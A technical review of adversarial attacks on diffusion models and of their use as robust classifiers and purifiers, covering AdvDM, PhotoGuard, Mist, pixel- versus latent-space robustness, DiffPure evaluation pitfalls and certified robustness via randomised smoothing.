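1. Pick a noise level t at random.
2. Draw Gaussian noise n, one random number for each pixel value.
3. Mix the image and the noise: xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·n. At low levels xₜ is almost the original image, and at the highest levels it is almost pure noise.
4. Give the network xₜ and t, and let it predict the noise.
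5. Adjust the weights θ to reduce the squared error ‖n − n_θ(xₜ, t)‖², where n_θ is the prediction.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.5, the noise drawn for it is −1, and the weights aₜ and bₜ are 0.8 and 0.6. The network receives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it predicts noise of −0.9, the squared error for that pixel is 0.01. A value of −0.2 could come from many combinations of image and noise, so the network can predict well only by learning what images usually look like.

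To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. SDEdit, a common editing method, adds a moderate amount of noise to an existing image and then denoises it, usually with a new prompt. Adding more noise lets the result differ more from the original. In inpainting, another kind of editing, the user marks a region and the model replaces only that region.

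A pixel-space diffusion model does all this with pixel values. A latent diffusion model first passes the image through an encoder, a separate network that compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, the code z = E(x). Training adds noise to the code, and the denoising network learns to remove it. After generation, a decoder turns the code into pixels. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues explain in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) that working on codes makes training more efficient and generation faster. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, is a latent model.

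### A presumption and its gaps

The presumption is that diffusion models have adversarial examples because they are deep networks, and deep networks have them. This argument is a reconstruction, but researchers do state its conclusion. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) report a belief that adversarial attacks work on diffusion models as they do on many other deep networks, and they trace it to successful attacks on latent diffusion models, not to a deduction. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey by Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), also compares the threats to diffusion models with those to traditional deep-learning systems.

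Generative training might help a classifier resist adversarial examples, because a model that has learned what real digits look like could be less confident about altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 with the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that can also classify digits. They could compute gradients through the MP-DBM's own classification procedure, whereas other generative models either didn't allow this or needed an ordinary classifier on top, which might have been the source of any vulnerability.

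The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits. At ε = 0.25, it misclassified 97.5% of adversarial ones, more than the ordinary maxout network did. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to protect a model, but they left open whether another form of generative training might protect it.

The MP-DBM failed at classifying images, so this result doesn't show what happens when a model generates or edits them. An image generator has no label to get wrong, so researchers usually count an attack as successful if the edit of the altered image is much worse than the edit of the original, or very different from it. Success is therefore a matter of degree. A classifier must also switch labels somewhere between a cat and a dog, which always gives an attacker a boundary to look for, whereas an image editor can change its output gradually.

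The output is also random. The same image and prompt give a different result for each draw of noise, so a perturbation has to work on average. Finally, diffusion models are trained on noisy inputs throughout. Training on random noise did little to protect the classifiers of 2014, but diffusion models train on much stronger noise and learn to remove it.

### Prompts and starting noise

Wei and colleagues describe attacks that alter the prompt, the starting noise, or an image that someone wants to edit or imitate. In one study they cite, changing five characters of the prompt substantially changed Stable Diffusion's pictures. In a second, the attacker tried to replace one object in the picture with another. The probability of success ranged from 60% to below 5%, and a swap could be much easier in one direction than in the other. In a third, shifting the average of the random noise disrupted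 the denoising process.

These attacks resemble adversarial examples only loosely, because a reader can see five changed characters in a prompt, and users of an image generator usually don't let anyone else choose their starting noise. Wei and colleagues also distinguish adversarial attacks, which are meant to produce incorrect results, from jailbreaks, which are meant to produce content that the model's safeguards should block.

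One search through prompts and starting noise found failures in DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-space model, as well as in Stable Diffusion. A model that resists altered images may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks through its prompt or starting noise.

Attacks on images most closely resemble attacks on classifiers, and people mostly use them for protection. An artist or photographer perturbs a picture before publishing it so that a diffusion model can't edit or imitate it properly. The owner is then technically the attacker, and anyone who wants to misuse the picture has to defend the model.

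### Raising the denoising error

AdvDM, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023, applies PGD to the loss that trains a diffusion model. *DIA* (2025), a paper on protecting images, credits it as the first attack to maximise this loss. Against a latent model, the problem is

maximise the average of ‖n − n_θ(zₜ, t)‖² over t and n, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where zₜ = aₜ·E(x + δ) + bₜ·n is the noisy code of the altered image. No one can compute this average exactly, so the attack estimates it from random draws:

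1. Encode the current version of the image.
2. Draw a noise level and some noise, and add the noise to the code.
3. Let the denoising network predict the noise, and compute the squared error.
4. Backpropagate the error through the denoising network and the encoder to the pixels.
5. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the error, and clip the result to the budget.
6. Repeat with new draws.

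Because the draws change, the perturbation has to work across many noise levels. Expectation over Transformation deals with randomised classifiers in the same way.

The attacker wants to spoil the edit, and the denoising error is an imperfect measure of this. Xue and Chen compared attacks at a budget of 16/255 using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of images are in the internal features of a network. Edits of unprotected pictures had an FID of 166 from a set of clean pictures. AdvDM raised this to 297. A variant that lowers the denoising error instead of raising it also damaged the edits, raising the FID to 221.

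Backpropagation through the denoising network takes a lot of computation. A later family of attacks, based on score distillation, skips it by treating the network's derivative as the identity. The gradient for the pixels is then the average of

(n_θ(zₜ, t) − n)·∂zₜ/∂x

up to a weighting factor. The attacker still has to run the denoising network forwards and to backpropagate through the encoder. BPDA makes a similar substitution, but here the purpose is to save time and memory.

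### PhotoGuard: the encoder or the whole process

Salman and colleagues, who include Mądry, developed two attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 under the name PhotoGuard. One attacks only the encoder:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The target z_target can be the code of a plain grey picture. PGD changes the photograph until its code resembles the grey picture's, while the photograph still looks the same to a person. The attack never runs the denoising network, so it needs much less computation than AdvDM.

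However, the model still follows the prompt. In one example, Salman and colleagues altered a photograph of two men watching tennis and asked for "two men in a wedding". The edit still showed two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. They therefore developed a second attack, on the complete editing process f:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x_target is the picture the process should produce, for example plain grey. The full attack backpropagates through every denoising step, which required more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few steps. This was enough to make the wedding suits disappear.

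They then made 60 edits of various images and compared the edits of altered images with those of the originals. Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical pictures:

| Perturbation | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Attack on the whole process | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Only the difference from the random-noise row measures an attack's effect. Salman and colleagues point out that the FID for both attacks is far from zero, but it is also far from zero for random noise, which they say leaves the edits almost unchanged. The SSIM varied from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the whole-process attack was better on average but probably not for every image.

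### Mist and the combined loss

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the two approaches:

maximise w·(average denoising error) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

Here y is a target picture and w is the weight on the denoising error. The attack used 100 PGD steps of 1/255 and a max-norm budget of 17/255, about twice the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

They tested whether this stopped Stable Diffusion from imitating Van Gogh's paintings. Textual inversion teaches the model a new "word" for a style and leaves its weights unchanged, while DreamBooth retrains the weights on the paintings. Liang and Wu generated 50 images each time and measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the source paintings. They repeated the tests after cropping 64 pixels from each side of the paintings and enlarging the rest to the original size. Low precision means the protection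 worked:

| Attack | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoising error only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Combined, w = 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Attacking the denoising error worked best against textual inversion. Against DreamBooth, it was weaker than the encoder attack and failed after cropping. Liang and Wu explain that DreamBooth changes the weights the denoising attack relies on, but not the encoder.

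The combined attack had some effect in all four tests, but was the best of the three only against DreamBooth without cropping. A weight w of 1,000 gave better results than 10,000 in both tests without cropping. Liang and Wu found no consistent pattern as they changed w and suspect that the two terms interfere. Each test used only 50 generated images, so small differences in the table mean little.

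The attack's effect depended heavily on the target picture. Against DreamBooth, an encoder attack aimed at a black picture raised the FID from 274 to 326, while one aimed at a photograph of a building raised it to 498. Liang and Wu suggest that a black picture is a poor target because it contains nothing for the model to learn by mistake.

### Which part of a latent model is weakest

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) compares attacks on different parts of Stable Diffusion v1.5. For each part, PGD changed the image to push that part's output as far as possible from its normal value. The attack took 15 steps of 0.01 with a max-norm budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. The tests covered 100 photographs with five prompts each.

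The paper measured how well each edit matched its prompt with the CLIP score, which comes from a network trained on pictures and their captions. It measured how similar the edit was to that of the original photograph with SSIM:

| Part attacked | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 1.00 |
| None, random noise added | 34.18 | 0.20 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.23 |
| Self-attention layers | 32.37 | 0.11 |
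| Cross-attention layers | 34.48 | 0.25 |
| ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.08 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.22 |

The ResNet blocks, convolutional parts of the denoising network, were the weakest on both measures. The cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, were hardly affected, probably because the prompt dominates their output. The encoder attack changed the edits slightly less than random noise did.

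This seems to contradict PhotoGuard, whose encoder attack was much stronger than random noise, and Xue and Chen's view that the encoder is the weak point. *DCT-Shield* (2025) also refers to convincing evidence that encoders are more vulnerable than denoising networks. Part of the disagreement comes from a difference between the attacks. PhotoGuard moves the code towards a chosen target, whereas the 2023 comparison only moves it away from its normal value. A large change in the code with no particular target may do less harm than a smaller one towards the code of a grey picture.

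The effect of an attack also depends on the task. For the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score from 34.4 to 33.04, slightly more than attacking the ResNet blocks, which lowered it to 33.44.

Such a comparison is also limited because, in a latent model, every pixel perturbation passes through the encoder before it reaches the denoising network. A successful attack on the ResNet blocks may therefore depend on the encoder enlarging the perturbation. Testing the denoising process without an encoder requires a pixel-space model.

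### Pixel-space models

Xue and Chen carried out this test. They noticed that all the earlier attacks had targeted latent models, mainly because Stable Diffusion was widely used. Salman and colleagues had written that their method could be adapted to other diffusion models, but they had chosen latent ones because all the popular open models were latent.

Xue and Chen attacked three latent and three pixel-space models with PGD on the denoising error, using the same max-norm budgets for all of them. They then edited the altered images with SDEdit and measured the FID of the results. A rise in FID means that the attack damaged the edits:

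| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | code | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | code | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | code | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

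The attack damaged every latent model at 4/255 but barely affected the pixel-space models even at 16/255. The latent model DiT and the pixel-space model Guided Diffusion are fairly comparable, because both were trained on ImageNet and Xue and Chen tested both on ImageNet photographs. At 16/255, the FID rose by 89 for DiT and by 1 for Guided Diffusion.

By other measures, the effects on the pixel-space models were small. At 16/255, the edits' LPIPS distance from the original images rose by 0.05 for Guided Diffusion and 0.06 for stage II of DeepFloyd IF, compared with 0.26 to 0.46 for the latent models. Xue and Chen also tried an improved version of Mist and PhotoGuard's attack on the whole process, and report that both failed against pixel-space models.

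The result for stage II is less convincing than the others. This stage enlarges a small picture and, unlike Guided Diffusion and stage I, receives a 64 × 64 copy of the image as a guide. The attack altered the large image but not the copy, so the model may have had a clean version to work from.

Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder. They cite measurements in which the encoder made a perturbation up to ten times as large in the latent code as in the pixels. A perturbation that looks small to a person can therefore be large for the denoising network. In a pixel-space model the perturbation stays small, and they argue that it doesn't easily fool a network trained to handle Gaussian noise of many strengths.

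The argument about noise is incomplete. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, for example, usually has values from −1 to 1 in a diffusion model, so a change of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale becomes 0.063. With the earlier example's weights of 0.8 for the image and 0.6 for the noise, the network receives a perturbation of 0.05 per value. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, twelve times the perturbation in any single value.

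But the image has 196,608 values, so small changes to them add up to a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 22. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.6 along any one direction. The perturbation is 37 times that size, so a network could still react to it. The noise hides it only at the highest levels. Latent models also train on noise of many strengths, so this training alone can't explain why pixel-space models are more robust. The evidence for their robustness comes mainly from the experiments.

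### A reply to Xue and Chen

An attack may fail only because the attacker chose the wrong loss, as happened repeatedly with defended classifiers. A later version of Xue and Chen's work, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, addresses this objection by adding adaptive attacks designed for pixel-space models, and reaches the same conclusion.

Shih, Peng and colleagues disagree in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*. They accept that the existing attacks fail against pixel-space models, but report one that works. Their attack adds the same noise to the original and the altered image, then compares the features each produces in the middle of the denoising network. It changes the image until those features are far apart, rather than trying to raise the final denoising error. If the network no longer represents a cat as a cat at that point, the edited image will probably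 not contain one.

Their attack also alters the image's code in an unrelated autoencoder and decodes the result, so that the changes look more natural than pixel noise. To keep the altered image close to the original, it limits the distance between the two images' features in a pretrained classifier. Shih and colleagues report that the attack succeeds against several pixel-space models and shows some resistance to common defences.

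The two results are compatible. Xue and Chen limited the change to each pixel, while Shih and colleagues limited a measure of how different the picture looks. An attack can stay within the second limit and still change some pixels by far more than 16/255. The reply shows that pixel-space models have adversarial examples in a broad sense, and that Xue and Chen's title is overstated. It doesn't show that these models are as fragile as latent ones under the same small max-norm budget, which would require an attack that succeeds on them at 4/255 or 8/255.

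### How well protection for artists holds up

The best-known protection for artists is Glaze, which Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It alters a painting so that a model trained on it learns a different style. *DIA* reports that Glaze uses a ready-made feature extractor instead of the target model's own encoder. Protection has since spread to other uses of diffusion models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) cites methods against face swapping, inpainting and turning photographs into video.

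Protection for a picture is useful only if it works against models the picture's owner has never seen. In the 2023 comparison of modules, perturbations made on Stable Diffusion v1.5 transferred well to versions 1.4 and 2.1, which have the same structure. They lowered the CLIP score from 32.0 to 28.5 on version 2.1, but only from 34.5 to 33.3 on InstructPix2Pix, an editor with a different structure. Perturbations made on version 2.1, however, had little effect on version 1.5.

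Recent papers report weaker transfer. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that protection often fails against unseen models or models with a different architecture. *MIRAGE* (2026) states that perturbations don't transfer from one diffusion model to another. The older results show that they can transfer between closely related models, but the claim may well hold for the editors people now use. Most of the powerful ones are commercial services whose weights are secret, and *MIRAGE* reports that existing methods don't protect images against them.

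Protective perturbations transfer to closed models less reliably than attacks on classifiers and multimodal language models, where perturbations made on public networks often fool closed ones. One likely reason is that a protective perturbation is fitted closely to one encoder, so it hardly changes the code produced by a commercial editor with a different encoder.

Ordinary handling of a picture can also weaken the protection. Cropping and enlarging the Van Gogh paintings weakened every form of Mist. In the 2023 module comparison, randomly resizing and padding the images raised the CLIP score after the ResNet attack from 29.9 back to 33.8, while JPEG compression raised it only to 30.8. A larger budget helps a perturbation survive compression, but *DCT-Shield* notes that it also leaves visible noise, which matters more to a painter than to someone testing a classifier.

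More seriously, Xue and Chen found that someone can use a pixel-space model to clean a protected picture before giving it to a latent model, because pixel-space models resist these perturbations. After they cleaned pictures protected by AdvDM, the FID of the edits was 161, compared with 297 for edits of the protected pictures and 166 for edits of unprotected ones. They report that the method removed every protection they tried, including Glaze and Mist. Cleaning with a latent model failed, as one would expect if protective perturbations transfer between related latent models.

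The order of events also favours the imitator. An adaptive attack on a classifier comes after the defence, but an artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing the picture. The imitator can then wait for a better model or a better way to remove the perturbation, and the artist can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, the university's own account of PhotoGuard, says the tool is not a panacea. Salman and colleagues argue that the developers of diffusion models, rather than individual users, should protect images. A developer knows its own model's weights and could supply perturbations made for that model, for instance through the service people use to edit images. This would solve the problem of unseen models only for developers who take part, and the protection in pictures published earlier would still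 have to work on each new model.

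## Diffusion models as classifiers and as filters

Unlike image editing, two other uses of diffusion models produce a label. The model can itself classify an image, or it can clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Robust accuracy has its usual meaning in both cases, so researchers can directly test whether diffusion models are as easy to fool as other networks.

### Classifying by denoising error

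Some diffusion models take a class name as an additional input. If noise half hides a picture of a cat, such a model usually predicts the noise better when it receives "cat" than when it receives "dog". Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use this difference to classify images:

1. Add noise to the image at many levels.
2. For each class y, let the model predict the noise, given y.
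3. Average the squared prediction errors over the noise levels.
4. Turn the averages into probabilities.

In the notation used earlier, steps 3 and 4 are

e(y) = average of wₜ·‖n − n_θ(xₜ, t, y)‖² over t and n

p(y | x) = exp(−e(y)) / Σₖ exp(−e(k))

where wₜ is the weight given to noise level t. The second formula comes from Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, the probability of a class given the image is proportional to the probability of the image given the class. The logarithm of the latter is at least −e(y) plus a constant, and the formula treats this lower bound as exact.

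Here is an example with invented errors for two classes and three noise levels:

| Noise level | Error given "cat" | Error given "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| High | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The probability of "cat" is exp(−2.0) / (exp(−2.0) + exp(−2.3)), or 0.57. Suppose an attacker changes the image so that the average errors become 2.2 and 2.1. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.48 and the label flips, although neither error has changed by more than 10%.

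The attacker can backpropagate through these errors to the pixels. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients hardly depend on the random noise: gradients from repeated draws had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. They could therefore run AutoAttack on the classifier directly. The classifier correctly labeled 93.6% of 512 clean CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy on these images was 35.9% at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 77.0% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

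This model works on pixels, like the models whose edits Xue and Chen could barely damage at 16/255, but it has adversarial examples for more than half of the test images at 8/255. The two results are compatible because a small shift in the difference between two errors is enough to change a label, while an editor that makes slightly worse noise predictions may still produce much the same picture.

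Even so, 35.9% is far above the robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers, which is close to zero at this budget. The training objective seems to be the reason. Chen and colleagues modified the network to predict the noise for all ten classes at once, and in one experiment trained it to classify with the cross-entropy loss instead of to denoise. It then classified 82.5% of clean test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The attack could therefore defeat a network of the same design, and the noise added during classification gave no protection by itself.

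Two later papers also find that diffusion models learn somewhat robust features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) builds classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) calls such features "partially robust" and uses them to improve adversarial training.

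Robustness also depends on how the classifier gets its label from the model. SBGC, an earlier classifier, uses a score-based model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. It computes each image's probability by integration instead of averaging denoising errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

They also analysed an ideal diffusion model, which has the lowest possible denoising error on both the training and the test images. Its classifier had 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But such a model has in effect memorised the test images, and its classifier favours the class whose stored images are closest to the input. The result shows that a perturbation of 8/255 doesn't move a photograph closer to the images of another class, but not that a model could learn to do as well on images it has never seen.

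### An extra step that is hard to attack

Chen and colleagues' complete method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), adjusts the image before classifying it. It takes five gradient steps that lower the model's denoising error without using a class name, and it changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The table compares it with the plain diffusion classifier and with a network adversarially trained on synthetic images, on the same 512 images:

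| Classifier | Clean | Max norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 0.01 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 9.76 |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 1.43 |

The plain classifier is slow because it runs the network once for every class at every noise level. This version of RDC predicts the noise for all classes at once, but it still takes over a hundred times as long as the adversarially trained network.

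RDC also did well on other data. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, its robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 39.1% for the plain classifier. On 256 images from nine broad ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 58.4%, less than two points above that of the best adversarially trained network. That difference is too small to mean much with so few images.

The 75.7% is higher than the 73.7% of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, but it is less reliable. With 512 images, the sampling error alone is almost four points in either direction. The attack is also weaker. RDC takes gradient steps of its own, so exact gradients require second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues could compute them only for a version with one adjustment step. That version's robust accuracy was 69.5% under attack with exact gradients and 69.9% with BPDA, which treats the adjustment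 as if it left the image unchanged. They concluded that BPDA was good enough and used it for the five-step version.

The agreement at one step is encouraging, but the approximation could get worse with each further step. *TARO* (2026), a paper on defences of this kind, argues that an attack without the second derivatives is not a true white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues also put the same adjustment in front of an ordinary classifier and attacked it with BPDA. Robust accuracy was 2.3% when each adjustment step used all noise levels and 71.7% when each step used one random level, although the two versions make the same adjustment on average. They say the randomness smooths out the peaks an attacker could exploit and did not hinder their evaluation. But a weakened attack would produce the same pattern. The robust accuracy of the plain diffusion classifier is therefore better evidence about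 the diffusion model itself, because that classifier's gradients are exact and nearly free of randomness.

### Purification: add noise, denoise, classify

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a diffusion model as a filter. Their method, DiffPure, works with an existing classifier and needs no retraining:

1. Choose a noise level t*.
2. Mix the input with noise up to that level.
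3. Denoise the result step by step with the diffusion model.
4. Give the cleaned image to the classifier.

The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the model then fills in the lost detail from what it has learned about images. If t* is too low, part of the perturbation remains. If it is too high, the noise also erases the object, and the model may draw something else in its place. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

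With small images of similar classes, there is little room between too little noise to remove an attack and too much to classify the image correctly. Chen and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of only 39.1% with DiffPure on 128 CIFAR-100 images. They suspect that even a little noise hides the details that distinguish such classes.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get closer together as more noise is added. The theorem is about whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular image gets its correct label back.

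"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure against AutoAttack on 512 images per data set. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.6%. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 67.8% and its robust accuracy 40.9%.

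### Why the first figures were too high

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower under later attacks with the same budget. Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) put it at 46.8%, using PGD with full gradients averaged over many noise draws. Chen and colleagues lowered the figure for DiffPure with a larger classifier from 71.3% to 44.5%. *ADBM* (2024) found 45.8%. The three results are close, although the researchers used different settings.

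One reason for the difference is that the gradient through the denoising process is hard to compute. Backpropagation normally stores the network's internal values at every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2-gigabyte diffusion model can need 25 gigabytes of memory after only five steps. DiffPure uses about a hundred steps. Nie and colleagues avoided storing these values by using the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and recovers the gradient by solving another equation. Its memory use stays constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small. Chen and colleagues judged the method insufficient for measuring robustness.

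They and *ADBM* used gradient checkpointing instead. This method stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which gives the exact gradient but takes more computation. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that earlier attacks also failed because the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes another shortcut, the surrogate process, in which the attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagates through those. This only approximates the full process, and the two can behave quite differently. When *ADBM* cut DiffPure's denoising from 100 steps to five, clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 68.8%. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still relies on surrogates, and calls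 exact gradients for DiffPure impossible because each attack step would require 100 runs of the network. Chen and colleagues had already computed these gradients, so they are possible but require a lot of computation.

The other reason is randomness. DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, and Nie and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 draws. By Chen and colleagues' measure, DiffPure's gradients are more than 640 times as random as those of the diffusion classifier.

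The original paper shows signs of both problems. Under BPDA, which approximates the gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4%, more than ten points higher than under AutoAttack with the adjoint method. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, clean accuracy rose slightly but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence.

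### What remains when the noise is fixed

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested how much of the protection comes from randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. DiffPure's robust accuracy then fell to 16.8%, according to Liu and Wei. The paper concludes that these filters rely on randomness to avoid attacks and cannot remove the perturbation. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as on noise.

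A real attacker can't know the noise in advance, so the figures of about 45% are closer to what the defence would achieve in practice, though they remain upper bounds. The 16.8% figure better measures how well the denoising itself works.

Liu and Wei found that denoising moved attacked images further from the originals, although they had expected the opposite. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the original was 1.08 after a PGD attack and 3.64 after denoising. The model replaces fine detail with other plausible detail, which depends mostly on the noise. Changing the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as changing the input within the attack budget.

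When Liu and Wei kept the noise fixed, however, the filter reduced differences between inputs. It shrank the radius of a cloud of slightly different copies of an image from 1.00 to 0.24. They call this compression genuine robustness because it doesn't depend on confusing the attacker. It mainly reduces changes that lead away from natural images. Changes that resemble natural variation largely survive, so an attacker can look for a perturbation of that kind.

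They attribute the rest of DiffPure's measured robustness to randomness and argue that averaging gradients doesn't remove this effect. If the best direction of attack differs for each noise draw, the average direction may work poorly for every draw.

DiffPure is weak partly because of the classifier behind its filter. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks couldn't make the diffusion model turn the picture into one of another class, but enough of the perturbation remained in the cleaned image to fool the ordinary classifier. When they kept DiffPure's filter but put a diffusion classifier behind it, robust accuracy in the same test rose from 53.5% to 69.9%. (The 53.5% is higher than their 44.5% because this test used a weaker attack.) DiffPure's low robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure how easily the diffusion model can be fooled.

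Even with exact gradients, an attack can make a purifier look more robust than it is by stopping too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent might use, and backpropagated exactly through every denoising step. On 20 pages, a longer attack with an additional APGD run lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points for another, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 30 points. Accuracy was still 30% and 35% at a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn a whole page grey. Unless guessing does about as well, the attack was still missing perturbations that would have worked.

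### Guarantees from denoising

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak attacks because its guarantee doesn't depend on any attack. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses denoised smoothing, which puts a diffusion model, in this case a publicly available one, in front of a standard classifier to get good labels for the noisy copies of each input.

Smoothing produces x + σ·n, while the diffusion model takes inputs of the form aₜ·x + bₜ·n. Multiplying the smoothed copy by aₜ makes the two expressions equal at the noise level where bₜ/aₜ = σ. With the weights 0.8 and 0.6 from the earlier example, σ is 0.75 on the model's own pixel scale. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) uses the same matching for sound recordings and reports that more noise protects better against large perturbations but lowers clean accuracy.

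Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, removed the separate classifier. They extended the diffusion classifier so that it can label noisy images directly, then applied randomised smoothing to it. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two Euclidean radii. The first two methods don't use a diffusion model:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1.0 |
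|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 23.0% |
| Older denoiser and standard classifier | 56.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and standard classifier | 73.8% | 31.0% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 38.2% |

The diffusion denoiser may outperform the older one partly because it was trained on additional images, which the diffusion classifier did not use. On 512 test images, the classifier's clean accuracy was 91.2% at the noise setting used for the smaller radius. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, its certified accuracy was 46.3% at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at radius 1.0.

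These radii are small by the standards of max-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.25 covers a change of about one brightness level in every value, and a radius of 1.0 covers a change of between four and five levels.

The computation is also enormous. The CIFAR-10 results used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, or 100 million runs of the network per image, though the paper prints a figure ten times as large. Denoised smoothing takes far less computation and remains in use. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its classifiers on diffusion denoisers.

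Denoised smoothing certifies the denoiser and the classifier together, so either could cause a low certified accuracy. The diffusion classifier uses only one network, and the 82.2% certified accuracy shows that a diffusion model can recognise objects through heavy noise well enough to support a proof. But the proof applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the plain diffusion classifier that AutoAttack fooled.

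For the plain classifier, Chen and colleagues proved a separate bound. Averaging the denoising error over random noise limits how fast the output can change, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of pixels. But the guaranteed radius can never exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156 in their tests, enough to change each value by less than one brightness level. The plain classifier kept 77.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so its true robustness to Euclidean perturbations could be well above the guarantee.
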